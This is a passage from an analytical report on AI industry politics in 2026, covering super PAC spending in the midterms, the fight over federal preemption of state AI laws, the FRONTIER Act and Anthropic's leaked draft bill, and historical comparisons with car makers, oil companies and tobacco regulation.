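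Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you". Graham's defeat is consistent with that, but it does not show that the committees' support hurt her, because she was already in trouble when they began supporting her.

### Why the win rates don't compare

Both networks claimed success after the election. The table sets their records beside the money, using Bloomberg's count and White's tracker.

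| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending, per Bloomberg | At least $54 million | Over $63 million (the group's own figure) |
| Direct spending on races in federal filings | $37.3 million by late November | $23.3 million by late October |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 | 10 |
| Largest item in the filings | $8.2 million against Bores | $13.2 million for Bores |

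Leading the Future's final figure may differ slightly because two of its races, including Mississippi's Senate contest, were still too close to call when Bloomberg counted. The first two rows differ because direct spending covers only efforts to elect or defeat particular candidates, while a network's total can also include issue advertising, staff and gifts to other committees.

On these numbers, Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of the time and Public First's won 59 percent. But a network can raise its rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. If campaign money had no effect, for example, favourites in safe seats might win 95 percent of the time and candidates in contested seats half the time. A network that backed 40 favourites and 8 candidates in contested seats could then expect 42 wins out of 48, or 88 percent. A network that backed 4 favourites and 13 candidates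 in contested seats could expect about 10 wins out of 17, or about 60 percent, even though neither network's spending changed any results.

These mixes of seats are invented, but the real networks did differ in this direction. Bloomberg noted that Leading the Future spread its money widely, including to many candidates who were in safe seats and had little record on AI. In Oklahoma, both networks supported Kevin Hern, the Republican frontrunner for a Senate seat, so his result could provide almost no evidence of which network was more effective.

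A November count is also a poor measure of money spent in primaries. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that Leading the Future was backing three Republicans who faced primary challengers in reliably Republican districts. The primary usually decides who represents such a district, so money can matter a great deal there even if the nominee wins easily in November. One of the three, Aaron Flint of Montana, was an exception, winning his primary but losing the general election. When CNBC counted primaries in July, in an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, Public First's candidates had won 10 of 11 races, with Bores the only loser. The group's win rate later fell from 91 to 59 percent, largely because more of its candidates had by then faced a general election.

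The Bores race distorts both groups' records. Leading the Future's 41 winners include only candidates it supported, so they leave out its most expensive victory, Bores's defeat. More than half of Public First's direct spending by late October went to the race, which counts as at most one loss in the group's win rate.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) sorts races by how competitive they were and tracks the spending in them. It finds that crypto and AI super PACs spent about $250 million between them, and that most of the money spent on races it could have affected went to losing candidates. Fairshake's overall win rate hides this, because its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's autumn results look similar, with defeats for Graham, Flint and Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina. White's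 method is much better than counting winners, but it can't separate ineffective spending from bad luck. Half of Leading the Future's direct spending supported Republicans, who did badly in close races everywhere.

Neither network spent much on the races that decided control of Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal records for The Intercept and found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's primary. Carson told CNBC in July that Public First planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, but it backed 17 congressional candidates.

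Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies feared a backlash and had underestimated how much people hate data centres. Leading the Future said instead that advertising does more in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. Both explanations could be true. The late rush to save Graham suggests the network was willing to fight in public when a friendly senator was in danger.

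### Voters and a Democratic year

By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll. In other exit polling, 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Stan reported.

These figures are bad news for anyone campaigning as an ally of the industry, but they don't measure support for what Public First wants. A voter who worries that a data centre will raise her electricity bill belongs in the 56 percent. She may have no opinion about whether a lab should test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, and she might be just as suspicious of a network that gets money from Anthropic.

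Democrats had many other reasons to do well. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Estimates soon after the vote showed Democrats gaining 29 House seats and seven Senate seats and taking control of both chambers, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms*. In a swing that large, a candidate's party is likely to matter far more than which AI network supports them.

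In Florida's 25th district, Public First, the safety camp's network, spent over $850,000 supporting Scott Singer, a Republican, and another $740,000 against one of his rivals. Leading the Future, the industry's network, spent over $300,000 supporting the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won in November. This was one of the few seats where the networks backed opposing candidates. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. The winners divided mainly by party rather than by network, which suggests that spending on AI policy did not decide these races.

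Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organisers launched in June with money from tech workers, stayed outside both networks. It campaigns for strong AI safety rules and workers' rights, and against what it sees as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. It spent over $1 million opposing Flint and the California representative Jimmy Gomez, who both lost, and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who took Gomez's seat. Its founder, Shaunna Thomas, called siding with the tech industry an "absolute catastrophe" for Republicans. Anthropic could expect the group's support for a strict safety law but perhaps for little else, because Anthropic is itself a very rich AI company.

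The election left the industry with two rival political organisations. White told NPR, in a report carried by WYSU (2026), that their antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The comparison fits the people better than the companies, because Anthropic barred its own gifts from being used in elections and OpenAI's main connection to Leading the Future was its president, who withdrew his second donation after his own staff objected. The networks may continue despite these decisions. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank and says it will spend again in 2028.

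Leading the Future can't be sure that the candidates it funds will support its position on AI regulation. The network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats it helped most, wants "federal guardrails" so that AI develops "carefully and transparently". The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Leading the Future can therefore lose many of its allies and still have enough to block a bill.

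## The fight over a federal AI law

Federal policymakers tried several times in 2025 and 2026 to stop states from regulating AI, first in Congress and then through the president and his agencies. Most of the industry wanted a single national standard, while Anthropic would accept overriding state laws only if a strong federal standard replaced them. By December 2026 Congress had passed neither kind of standard, and the leading House bill was being revised to protect stricter state rules.

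### The ten-year ban and the executive order

In mid-2025 a large budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Dario Amodei opposed the ban that June in an essay covered in CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their safety policies voluntarily and that no federal law required them to. A ban would therefore have left the public relying on the companies' goodwill. He proposed a national transparency standard instead.

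On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the vote as a defeat for tech companies. The companies argued largely through trade groups, so it is hard to tell how much any single company wanted the ban. OpenAI had already asked for federal rules in its 2024 letter about SB 1047. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with the goal of a single federal standard.

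That November, the chief economist of CCIA, one of the trade groups that later supported Anthropic in court, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue he expected from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the association's own assumptions.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, and it denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order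 could work only by persuading judges or by making states fear lawsuits and lost money.

The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Musk had backed California's AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but that support did not extend to state regulation in general.

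In December 2025 Anthropic called for a federal standard in a post about how it would comply with SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also thought it would make a good national standard. But Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported that he called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing and tell the states to do the same.

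The White House offered Congress a legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and protections for children, electricity customers and intellectual property. CCIA's Matt Schruers welcomed its urgency but warned that an overly restrictive approach might invite legal challenges. EPIC thought the framework did too little to protect people. The individual labs' positions on it are unclear.

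In July the Federal Trade Commission tried another approach, seeking comment on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC said that the commission had no power to preempt state law.

### Why opponents of regulation wanted a statute

The administration had begun to intervene in AI itself by then. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Officials who had spent months dismissing national-security risks from AI started to take them seriously.

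On 12 June, US export controls made Anthropic halt access to two models. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government also managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model, Constantin reported. These interventions led executives who had supported Trump's deregulation to complain that Biden's proposals would have hurt them less.

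Their complaint makes sense even for someone who dislikes regulation. If a lab has promised customers a new model in June, a statute lets it find out in advance which tests to run, who can stop the launch and where to appeal. If officials instead decide each case as it arises, the lab may not learn the rules until officials stop the launch, and a competitor with better White House connections may face different rules.

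A federal statute also gave the companies a chance to bargain over state laws. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its federal blueprint on 2 June, a day after a White House order on AI innovation and security and the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. About a week later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei said the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail "high standards of safety". Both companies wanted a federal law, but OpenAI put more emphasis on replacing state laws and Anthropic on what the federal law would contain.

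Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act in early June, the same week as OpenAI's blueprint. It drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock called it the best federal framework yet for frontier safety but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

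Roll Call (2026) reported that Brad Carson, who also co-founded the election network Public First, called that preemption a "generational mistake". He said it would turn the minimum that states had set into a maximum. His advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, bought advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would administer the bill's requirements. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) and the bill's text. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above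 it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register with Commerce |
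| Very large | Over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI | Hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

A start-up that spent $300 million training a model above the computing threshold would have to publish a report and disclose incidents, but it would not need an auditor. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods allowed developers to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, only Congress could bring that model under the Act.

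The annual audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, and the bill copies the Illinois rule for how long developers must keep the reports. Evaluators of the largest developers would have a harder job, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of an engineered epidemic. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these assessments, but two competent evaluators could still reach opposite conclusions.

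Evaluators would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Commerce could refuse or revoke an evaluator's licence if the evaluator was not independent of the AI industry. It could also revoke the licence if models the evaluator had approved turned out to be unsafe, which gives evaluators a reason to be strict even though the developer chooses them. But the bill would protect evaluators from most lawsuits over a catastrophe.

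An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. On a preliminary finding, the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days. The Secretary could do this without warning the developer first if the danger was too urgent to allow notice. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The developer could demand a hearing and then go to court.

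No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit addresses part of the executives' complaint about improvised interventions. It might not have prevented the June halt, though, because the government could say that export controls serve a different purpose.

### A strict state law and a weak one

Section 9 of the July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

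- transparency about catastrophic risks
- outside audits and evaluations
- incident reporting

States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, set terms for their own purchases and enforce general laws such as negligence law. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers laws already in force, but Trahan's July summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets.

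On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, which would leave in place any state law more protective than the federal one. The table shows how both versions of the bill would affect California's deadline for incident reports and the evaluations in the Massachusetts Senate proposal, assuming the proposal becomes law. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* gives California's deadline as 15 days. The table takes the federal duties from the July text.

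| State rule | Federal rule | July version | November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: report incidents within 15 days | Within 72 hours | State rule falls | State rule falls |
| Massachusetts: evaluate models at least every 120 days | At least every six months | State rule falls | State rule survives |

The July and November bills would have the same effect on the weak rule, California's 15-day reporting deadline. Under either bill, a California lab would have to report to the federal government within 72 hours, so the public would lose little if the state deadline went away. The state's attorney general could also ask to receive the federal reports. The bills differ in their effect on the strict rule, which Massachusetts has proposed. The largest labs would need only two outside assessments a year under the July bill, but at least three under the November bill if Massachusetts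 passed its proposal.

Real laws would be harder to compare than these two deadlines. For example, Massachusetts might require more frequent evaluations, while the federal law might require evaluators to have a licence. Somebody would have to decide whether "more protective" applies to a whole law or to each rule within it. If it applies to each rule, a lab could satisfy both governments by having a licensed evaluator report every 120 days.

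### Anthropic's leaked draft

Senators were negotiating a separate bill. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill being prepared by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had given it momentum. That same week, Maria Cantwell, the lead Democrat on the Commerce Committee, publicly raised concerns. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go.

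While these talks continued, Anthropic shared its own draft bill with a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the draft, and the company confirmed in mid-October that it was circulating the text. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* summarised the main provisions, which the table compares with the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

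| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that justifies blocking a model | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Who can block it | The Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks |
| Outside evaluators | Licensed by Commerce | Registered with Commerce, without a licence |
| State rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | Overridden | Overridden |

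The draft would also require safety frameworks, reports on new models and whistleblower protections. Companies could pay their evaluators directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said no other frontier lab had proposed as much. He preferred its rules on evaluators' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act. But he thought the draft was weaker overall, because it gave the government almost no power to write detailed rules and made an emergency shutdown harder. He added that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome checks.

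Most of the other critics Mowshowitz quoted in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* were harsher. Nathan Calvin, who has campaigned for state AI safety laws, objected most to the combination of two provisions. The draft seemed to stop states and their courts from suspending a dangerous model, while setting what he called an "absurdly high bar" for the federal government to do so. He thought the draft would protect people less from catastrophes than existing law did.

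Eight states suing OpenAI had asked for a court order to stop it from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. If Calvin read the draft correctly, its first provision could have blocked such an order, even though Anthropic's own chief executive had called for slower development a month earlier.

Scott Wiener said the draft did not do enough for public safety. According to iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), David Sacks argued that it went too far, because its lower threshold for counting a model as "frontier" could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. Anthropic's June framework had avoided that problem by exempting developers with little AI revenue and modest research budgets. Whether Sacks was right depends on whether the draft kept that exemption.

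That framework was also the critics' best evidence against the company. In it, Anthropic (2026) said Congress should not override state law unless the federal regime matched or exceeded "the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Alex Bores, who had lost his House primary in June, argued that the draft did not meet this standard and so should not have overridden any state law. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill was consistent with the framework.

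Bores had the stronger argument on evaluators. The June framework had suggested that the government rate them and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, and had raised the possibility of licences, but the draft let companies choose from a register. The critics had a weaker case on court orders, because the framework had already listed them as one way to keep an agency from abusing its power. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* went too far in saying that the draft contradicted the company's June statement. That statement said states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", and the draft proposed a federal law whose strength was in dispute.

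Anthropic also had a reason, largely unrelated to profit, to want a judge involved. The Trump administration had blacklisted the company and forced it to suspend two models, so its lawyers could easily imagine a hostile official using an emergency power against it. Bullock acknowledged that concern. But the same clause would also protect Anthropic from an official who was right about the danger, and the company would benefit commercially in either case.

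Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs, replied on 18 October. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his statement at length. Cimino called the draft a starting point for discussion that left out newer ideas such as pacing, and he promised several changes:

- The company would rewrite the preemption language so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.
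- It would reconsider the thresholds for harm, which it had taken from California law.
- It would look for ways to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators.

He defended court approval but said the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the draft had overridden state laws because some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a bill that did not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level.

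Mowshowitz rejected this reasoning. He argued that support for regulation had grown since July and that Democrats were about to gain seats, so nobody needed Anthropic's compromise any more. He also said that an incident like the Hugging Face breach would not meet any of the draft's thresholds. He is right about the threshold for blocking a model but seems wrong about the one for reporting, since Cimino said developers would have to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems. The FRONTIER Act, which Mowshowitz preferred, sets the same threshold for blocking.

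Anthropic and the public-interest groups disagreed very little until a bill was drafted, when they found that they had different ideas of what counts as a strong federal law. Americans for Responsible Innovation also accepts preemption in return for a strong federal law, provided that preemption is limited to the functions Congress has "expressly chosen to occupy". Anthropic's June framework uses the same phrase. The group adds that the government must approve any private evaluator and must always be able to act when private evaluation fails.

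The dispute did not end the alliance. The critics wanted a better bill from Anthropic, and the company accepted several of their points within days but had not published a final text by 22 October. Amodei's November proposals to block models above set capability thresholds were tougher, though the summer's incidents and the election may have influenced them as much as the critics did.

### After the Democratic victory

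Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act after Democrats won both chambers. Her new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by 29 November.

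It is unclear where the large developers stand on the revised bill. Floor preemption leaves states more authority than Anthropic asked for in June, when it was willing to let a strong federal law replace state rules on testing and reporting. It would defeat much of the purpose of a federal law for OpenAI, since Massachusetts could still require the evaluations the company opposes. Meta had already taken back $25 million of the $65 million it had committed to political spending on AI, which suggests it is less willing to fight openly but doesn't show whether it supports the bill.

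CCIA wasn't among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the July version. At a panel on 1 December, Schruers said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies want a consistent national approach. Floor preemption wouldn't give them one. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers also wanted lawmakers to define what an audit measures before requiring one.

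Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but objected to the federal proposal's three-year limit on state action. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Support for state rules therefore does not depend entirely on party. Business leaders are also divided, and one group of them, the Leadership Now Project, called for mandatory incident reports and a government power to stop catastrophically risky models.

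Nvidia's Jensen Huang, one of the best-known opponents of new rules, lost much of his standing in Congress that month. The New York Times reported on 29 October that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. He acknowledged an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board, according to Lau and colleagues. The affair is no evidence against his arguments about AI safety laws, but the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren said it showed why Congress could not trust him to operate without regulation. The scandal affected chip export policy more directly. Lawmakers rewrote the AI OVERWATCH Act to ban sales of the most advanced chips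 to China permanently, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. The scandal was largely why Anthropic got closer to the export rules it wanted, which Nvidia had fought.

None of the three panellists expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, so they will need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and Trump could still veto the bill. Floor preemption makes those Republican votes harder to win because it removes the main concession the industry and its allies in Congress had hoped for in return for accepting federal rules.

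## How three older industries divided over regulation

American car makers, oil companies and cigarette makers have all split publicly over whether to accept binding rules, but none of the three industries divided permanently into two camps. The car makers' dispute is closest to the current fight in Congress, because it was about whether a state may set stricter rules than the federal government.

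### Car makers and California

The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter emissions limits than the federal government if it gets a federal waiver, and other states may copy them. In 2018 the first Trump administration proposed ending that authority for greenhouse gases. It also wanted to hold average fuel economy at 37 miles per gallon instead of letting it rise to 47 (Fortune, 2019). On 25 July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW announced their own agreement with California. The four made up 30 percent of US car sales, according to *California Strikes Deal with Four Automakers* (Cooke, 2019), a statement from an advocacy group that favours strict limits.

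The terms were stricter than Trump's proposal but easier than California's existing rules, according to the California Air Resources Board's *California and major automakers reach groundbreaking framework agreement on clean emission standards*. Emissions would fall by 3.7 percent a year for five years instead of 4.7 percent a year for four. A fleet averaging 300 grams of carbon dioxide per mile would reach just under 250 on either schedule, but the companies would have an extra year. They would also earn extra credits for selling electric cars. In return, they promised to meet the limits nationwide and not to challenge California's programmes. This was a good deal for any company that expected California to win in court.

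That October, General Motors (GM), Toyota, Fiat Chrysler and ten smaller car makers joined a lawsuit on the federal government's side. Their spokesman complained of "multiple, overlapping and inconsistent standards", much as OpenAI later complained about state AI laws. They too opposed a freeze and asked Trump and California to compromise on one national rule that tightened every year. *Automakers side with Trump in legal fight with California* (Krisher and Knickmeyer, 2019) quotes a consultant, Alan Baum, as saying that GM, Fiat Chrysler and Toyota made more money from large, inefficient vehicles than most of their competitors. That explains much of the split, but not Ford's choice, because Ford also depended heavily on big pickup trucks.

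The four companies that had sided with California soon faced an antitrust inquiry. Trump criticised their deal on Twitter on 21 August 2019, and the Justice Department wrote to them a week later. The U.S. Department of Justice (2020) explained that the announcement suggested a pact among competitors because it had a single block of signatures and the words "we all agree". It closed the inquiry after finding that each company had agreed only with California.

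John Elias, a lawyer in the department's antitrust division, told Congress that political appointees had ordered the investigation the day after Trump's tweets and that the staff assigned to it had "grave concerns", according to a letter from Senator Sheldon Whitehouse (2020). He said only that the timing could lead someone to infer a political motive. The department said it had begun looking at press reports about the deal in early August. Both accounts could be true, since reading about a deal is a smaller step than opening an investigation.

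The distinction between separate and joint agreements mattered again in 2023, when four companies that make about 99 percent of America's heavy trucks signed a single agreement with California. They promised to follow the state's rules even if a court found that California had no power to impose them. The Federal Trade Commission (2025) investigated, and the companies promised never to enforce the agreement against one another. The commission did not find that they had broken the law, and it was part of an administration that opposed California's rules. Still, AI companies worried about antitrust law might choose to make separate promises to a government rather than sign a joint agreement.

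In August 2020 the four car makers turned their voluntary terms into binding agreements, Autoblog (2020) reported. The group on the other side broke up after Joe Biden won the election in November. JURIST's *GM withdraws support from Trump administration litigation on California auto emissions* (2020) reports that GM left that month. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, wrote that the company's goals for electric cars were "aligned" with Biden's and California's, according to KQED's *GM Abandons Trump's Battle With California Over Clean Car Rules*. Nissan left in December.

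Toyota, Fiat Chrysler and the others withdrew on 2 February 2021, about 15 months after joining the case. Their group said it wanted to "unify the auto industry behind a single national program", according to Bloomberg Law's *Stellantis, Toyota End Backing of Trump-Era Fight on Emissions* (2021). Companies from both sides were already lobbying together again that day, when a trade association representing GM and Toyota as well as Honda and Volkswagen asked Biden for limits roughly midway between Trump's and Obama's (Shepardson, *Toyota, Fiat Chrysler drop support for Trump effort to bar California emissions*, 2021).

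Positions kept changing with the presidency. The Biden administration restored California's authority in 2022, according to KQED's *Automotive Giant Stellantis Agrees to Follow Strict California Emissions Standards*. Stellantis, the successor to Fiat Chrysler, made its own deal with the state on 19 March 2024, according to the Governor of California's *Stellantis Partners with California on Clean Car Standards* (2024).

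In December 2025 Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, joined the head of Stellantis and a GM plant manager at the White House while Trump announced weaker fuel-economy rules (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Outlines Plan to Unwind Biden-Era Car Mileage Mandates*, 2025). Farley praised Trump for "aligning fuel economy standards with market realities". But Michigan Public's *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards* (2025) reported that Ford was still planning an affordable electric pickup, and that Farley had told investors "maybe the regulations evolve".

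### The Global Climate Coalition

The Global Climate Coalition began in June 1989 as a project of the National Association of Manufacturers and opposed mandatory cuts in carbon emissions. It grew from 16 member organisations to 79 in two years, according to *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022). More of its members came from electricity, coal, steel and rail than from oil and gas, but the American Petroleum Institute represented all the major oil companies from the start.

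In December 1995, the Global Climate Coalition's own scientists told it that human-driven climate change was an established fact. The coalition kept arguing that the science was too uncertain to justify mandatory cuts, and BP left in October 1996. A photograph in Grist shows activists protesting at Shell's shareholders' meeting in May 1997, when Shell was still a member. Shell left in 1998, Ford in December 1999, and GM a few months later.

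Shareholders and campaigners had been pressing companies to leave, and membership was also becoming less useful. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 to set conditions for any climate treaty. The Kyoto Protocol, which negotiators adopted that December, did not meet those conditions because it exempted developing countries from cuts. A coalition official told Brulle that many American firms "thought that the treaty would never be ratified, so they turned their attention elsewhere." This may explain many later departures, but not BP's, which came before the Senate vote.

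Companies also had little money at stake when they left, since dues in 1994 were at most $10,000 per company. From March 2000 the coalition admitted only trade associations. It stopped operating in the summer of 2001, after President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty, and announced on 29 January 2002 that it had disbanded.

The companies that left did not consistently support binding rules afterwards. BP first set a voluntary target for its own emissions. In 2007 its American arm helped found the US Climate Action Partnership, which asked Congress for mandatory limits with tradable permits, and Shell and Ford later joined. BP left the partnership in February 2010, while climate legislation was stalled in the Senate. Ford's trade association sued California in 2004 to stop the state's first greenhouse-gas limits for cars. BP and Shell also remained in the American Petroleum Institute,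 which opposed binding limits.

A company's departure from a lobbying group is therefore weak evidence that the company wants regulation. Anthropic's departure from the Information Technology Industry Council is better evidence, because Anthropic supported the three bills the council was trying to block.

### Philip Morris and the FDA

On 22 June 2009 President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro and sold about half of America's cigarettes, had supported FDA regulation for most of the decade. Its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the law. Two months after Obama signed it, they sued to overturn its marketing restrictions, and Philip Morris did not join them.

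Critics called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". It restricts advertising, which little-known brands need more than famous ones. Cigarettes on sale by 15 February 2007 could stay on the market without FDA review, while later products had to satisfy the agency. A small company with a new cigarette would have to pay for scientific and legal work that Philip Morris could avoid for its existing brands. The law also bars the FDA from banning all cigarettes or requiring them to contain no nicotine, which protects the whole industry. But the fees that fund the FDA's work depend on market share, so Philip Morris owed the most.

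Health groups such as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids supported the law because without it the FDA could not regulate tobacco. The Supreme Court had ruled in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) that Congress had not given the agency that power. The groups wanted the FDA to control ingredients, limit marketing to children and stop companies from selling "light" cigarettes as if they were safer. Earlier bills had failed, and the market leader's support made this one easier to pass. Some public-health researchers disagreed, including Michael Siegel of Boston University, who feared that smokers would take FDA oversight as a sign that cigarettes had become safer.

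The health groups could be right about the law's benefits even if the critics were right about why Philip Morris wanted it. Philip Morris had broken with its rivals over the law, but in 2015 it joined one of them, R.J. Reynolds, in suing the FDA over when companies needed permission to change a product's label.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, described this sort of alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983. His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Regulators like these laws because they are easy to administer. Baptists support them because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because they can sell illegal alcohol without competition. The two groups don't have to cooperate or even like each other.

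Yandle had gone into government expecting to teach regulators economics, and was surprised to find companies defending costly rules. He concluded that businesses often want regulation because it can protect them from competitors, new technology and losses. A rule that also serves a popular moral cause will be hard to repeal, and its details will probably suit the businesses that support it. Their support should weaken if new information, or changes in technology or costs, make the rule less useful to them. The tobacco law fits this account well.

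The car makers fit Yandle's theory less neatly. A week before GM changed sides, it announced a new battery chemistry that it expected to make electric cars as cheap as petrol cars within five years. The theory predicts that a company with cheaper batteries will object less to strict emissions limits. But GM also changed sides just after an election, so it is hard to separate the effect of the batteries from that of the election. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that Yandle's article leaves out voters, which is a serious omission for a dispute that ended when the president lost.

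Opponents of a rule can also have a moral cause. The Trump administration argued that freezing fuel-economy standards would cut the average price of a car by about $2,700 and save lives by letting more people afford newer, safer ones. Consumer Reports replied that the owner of a 2026 car would pay over $3,300 more for petrol under the freeze. Susan Dudley, drawing on her experience in several administrations, concluded in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that which moral arguments win depends heavily on who is in power.

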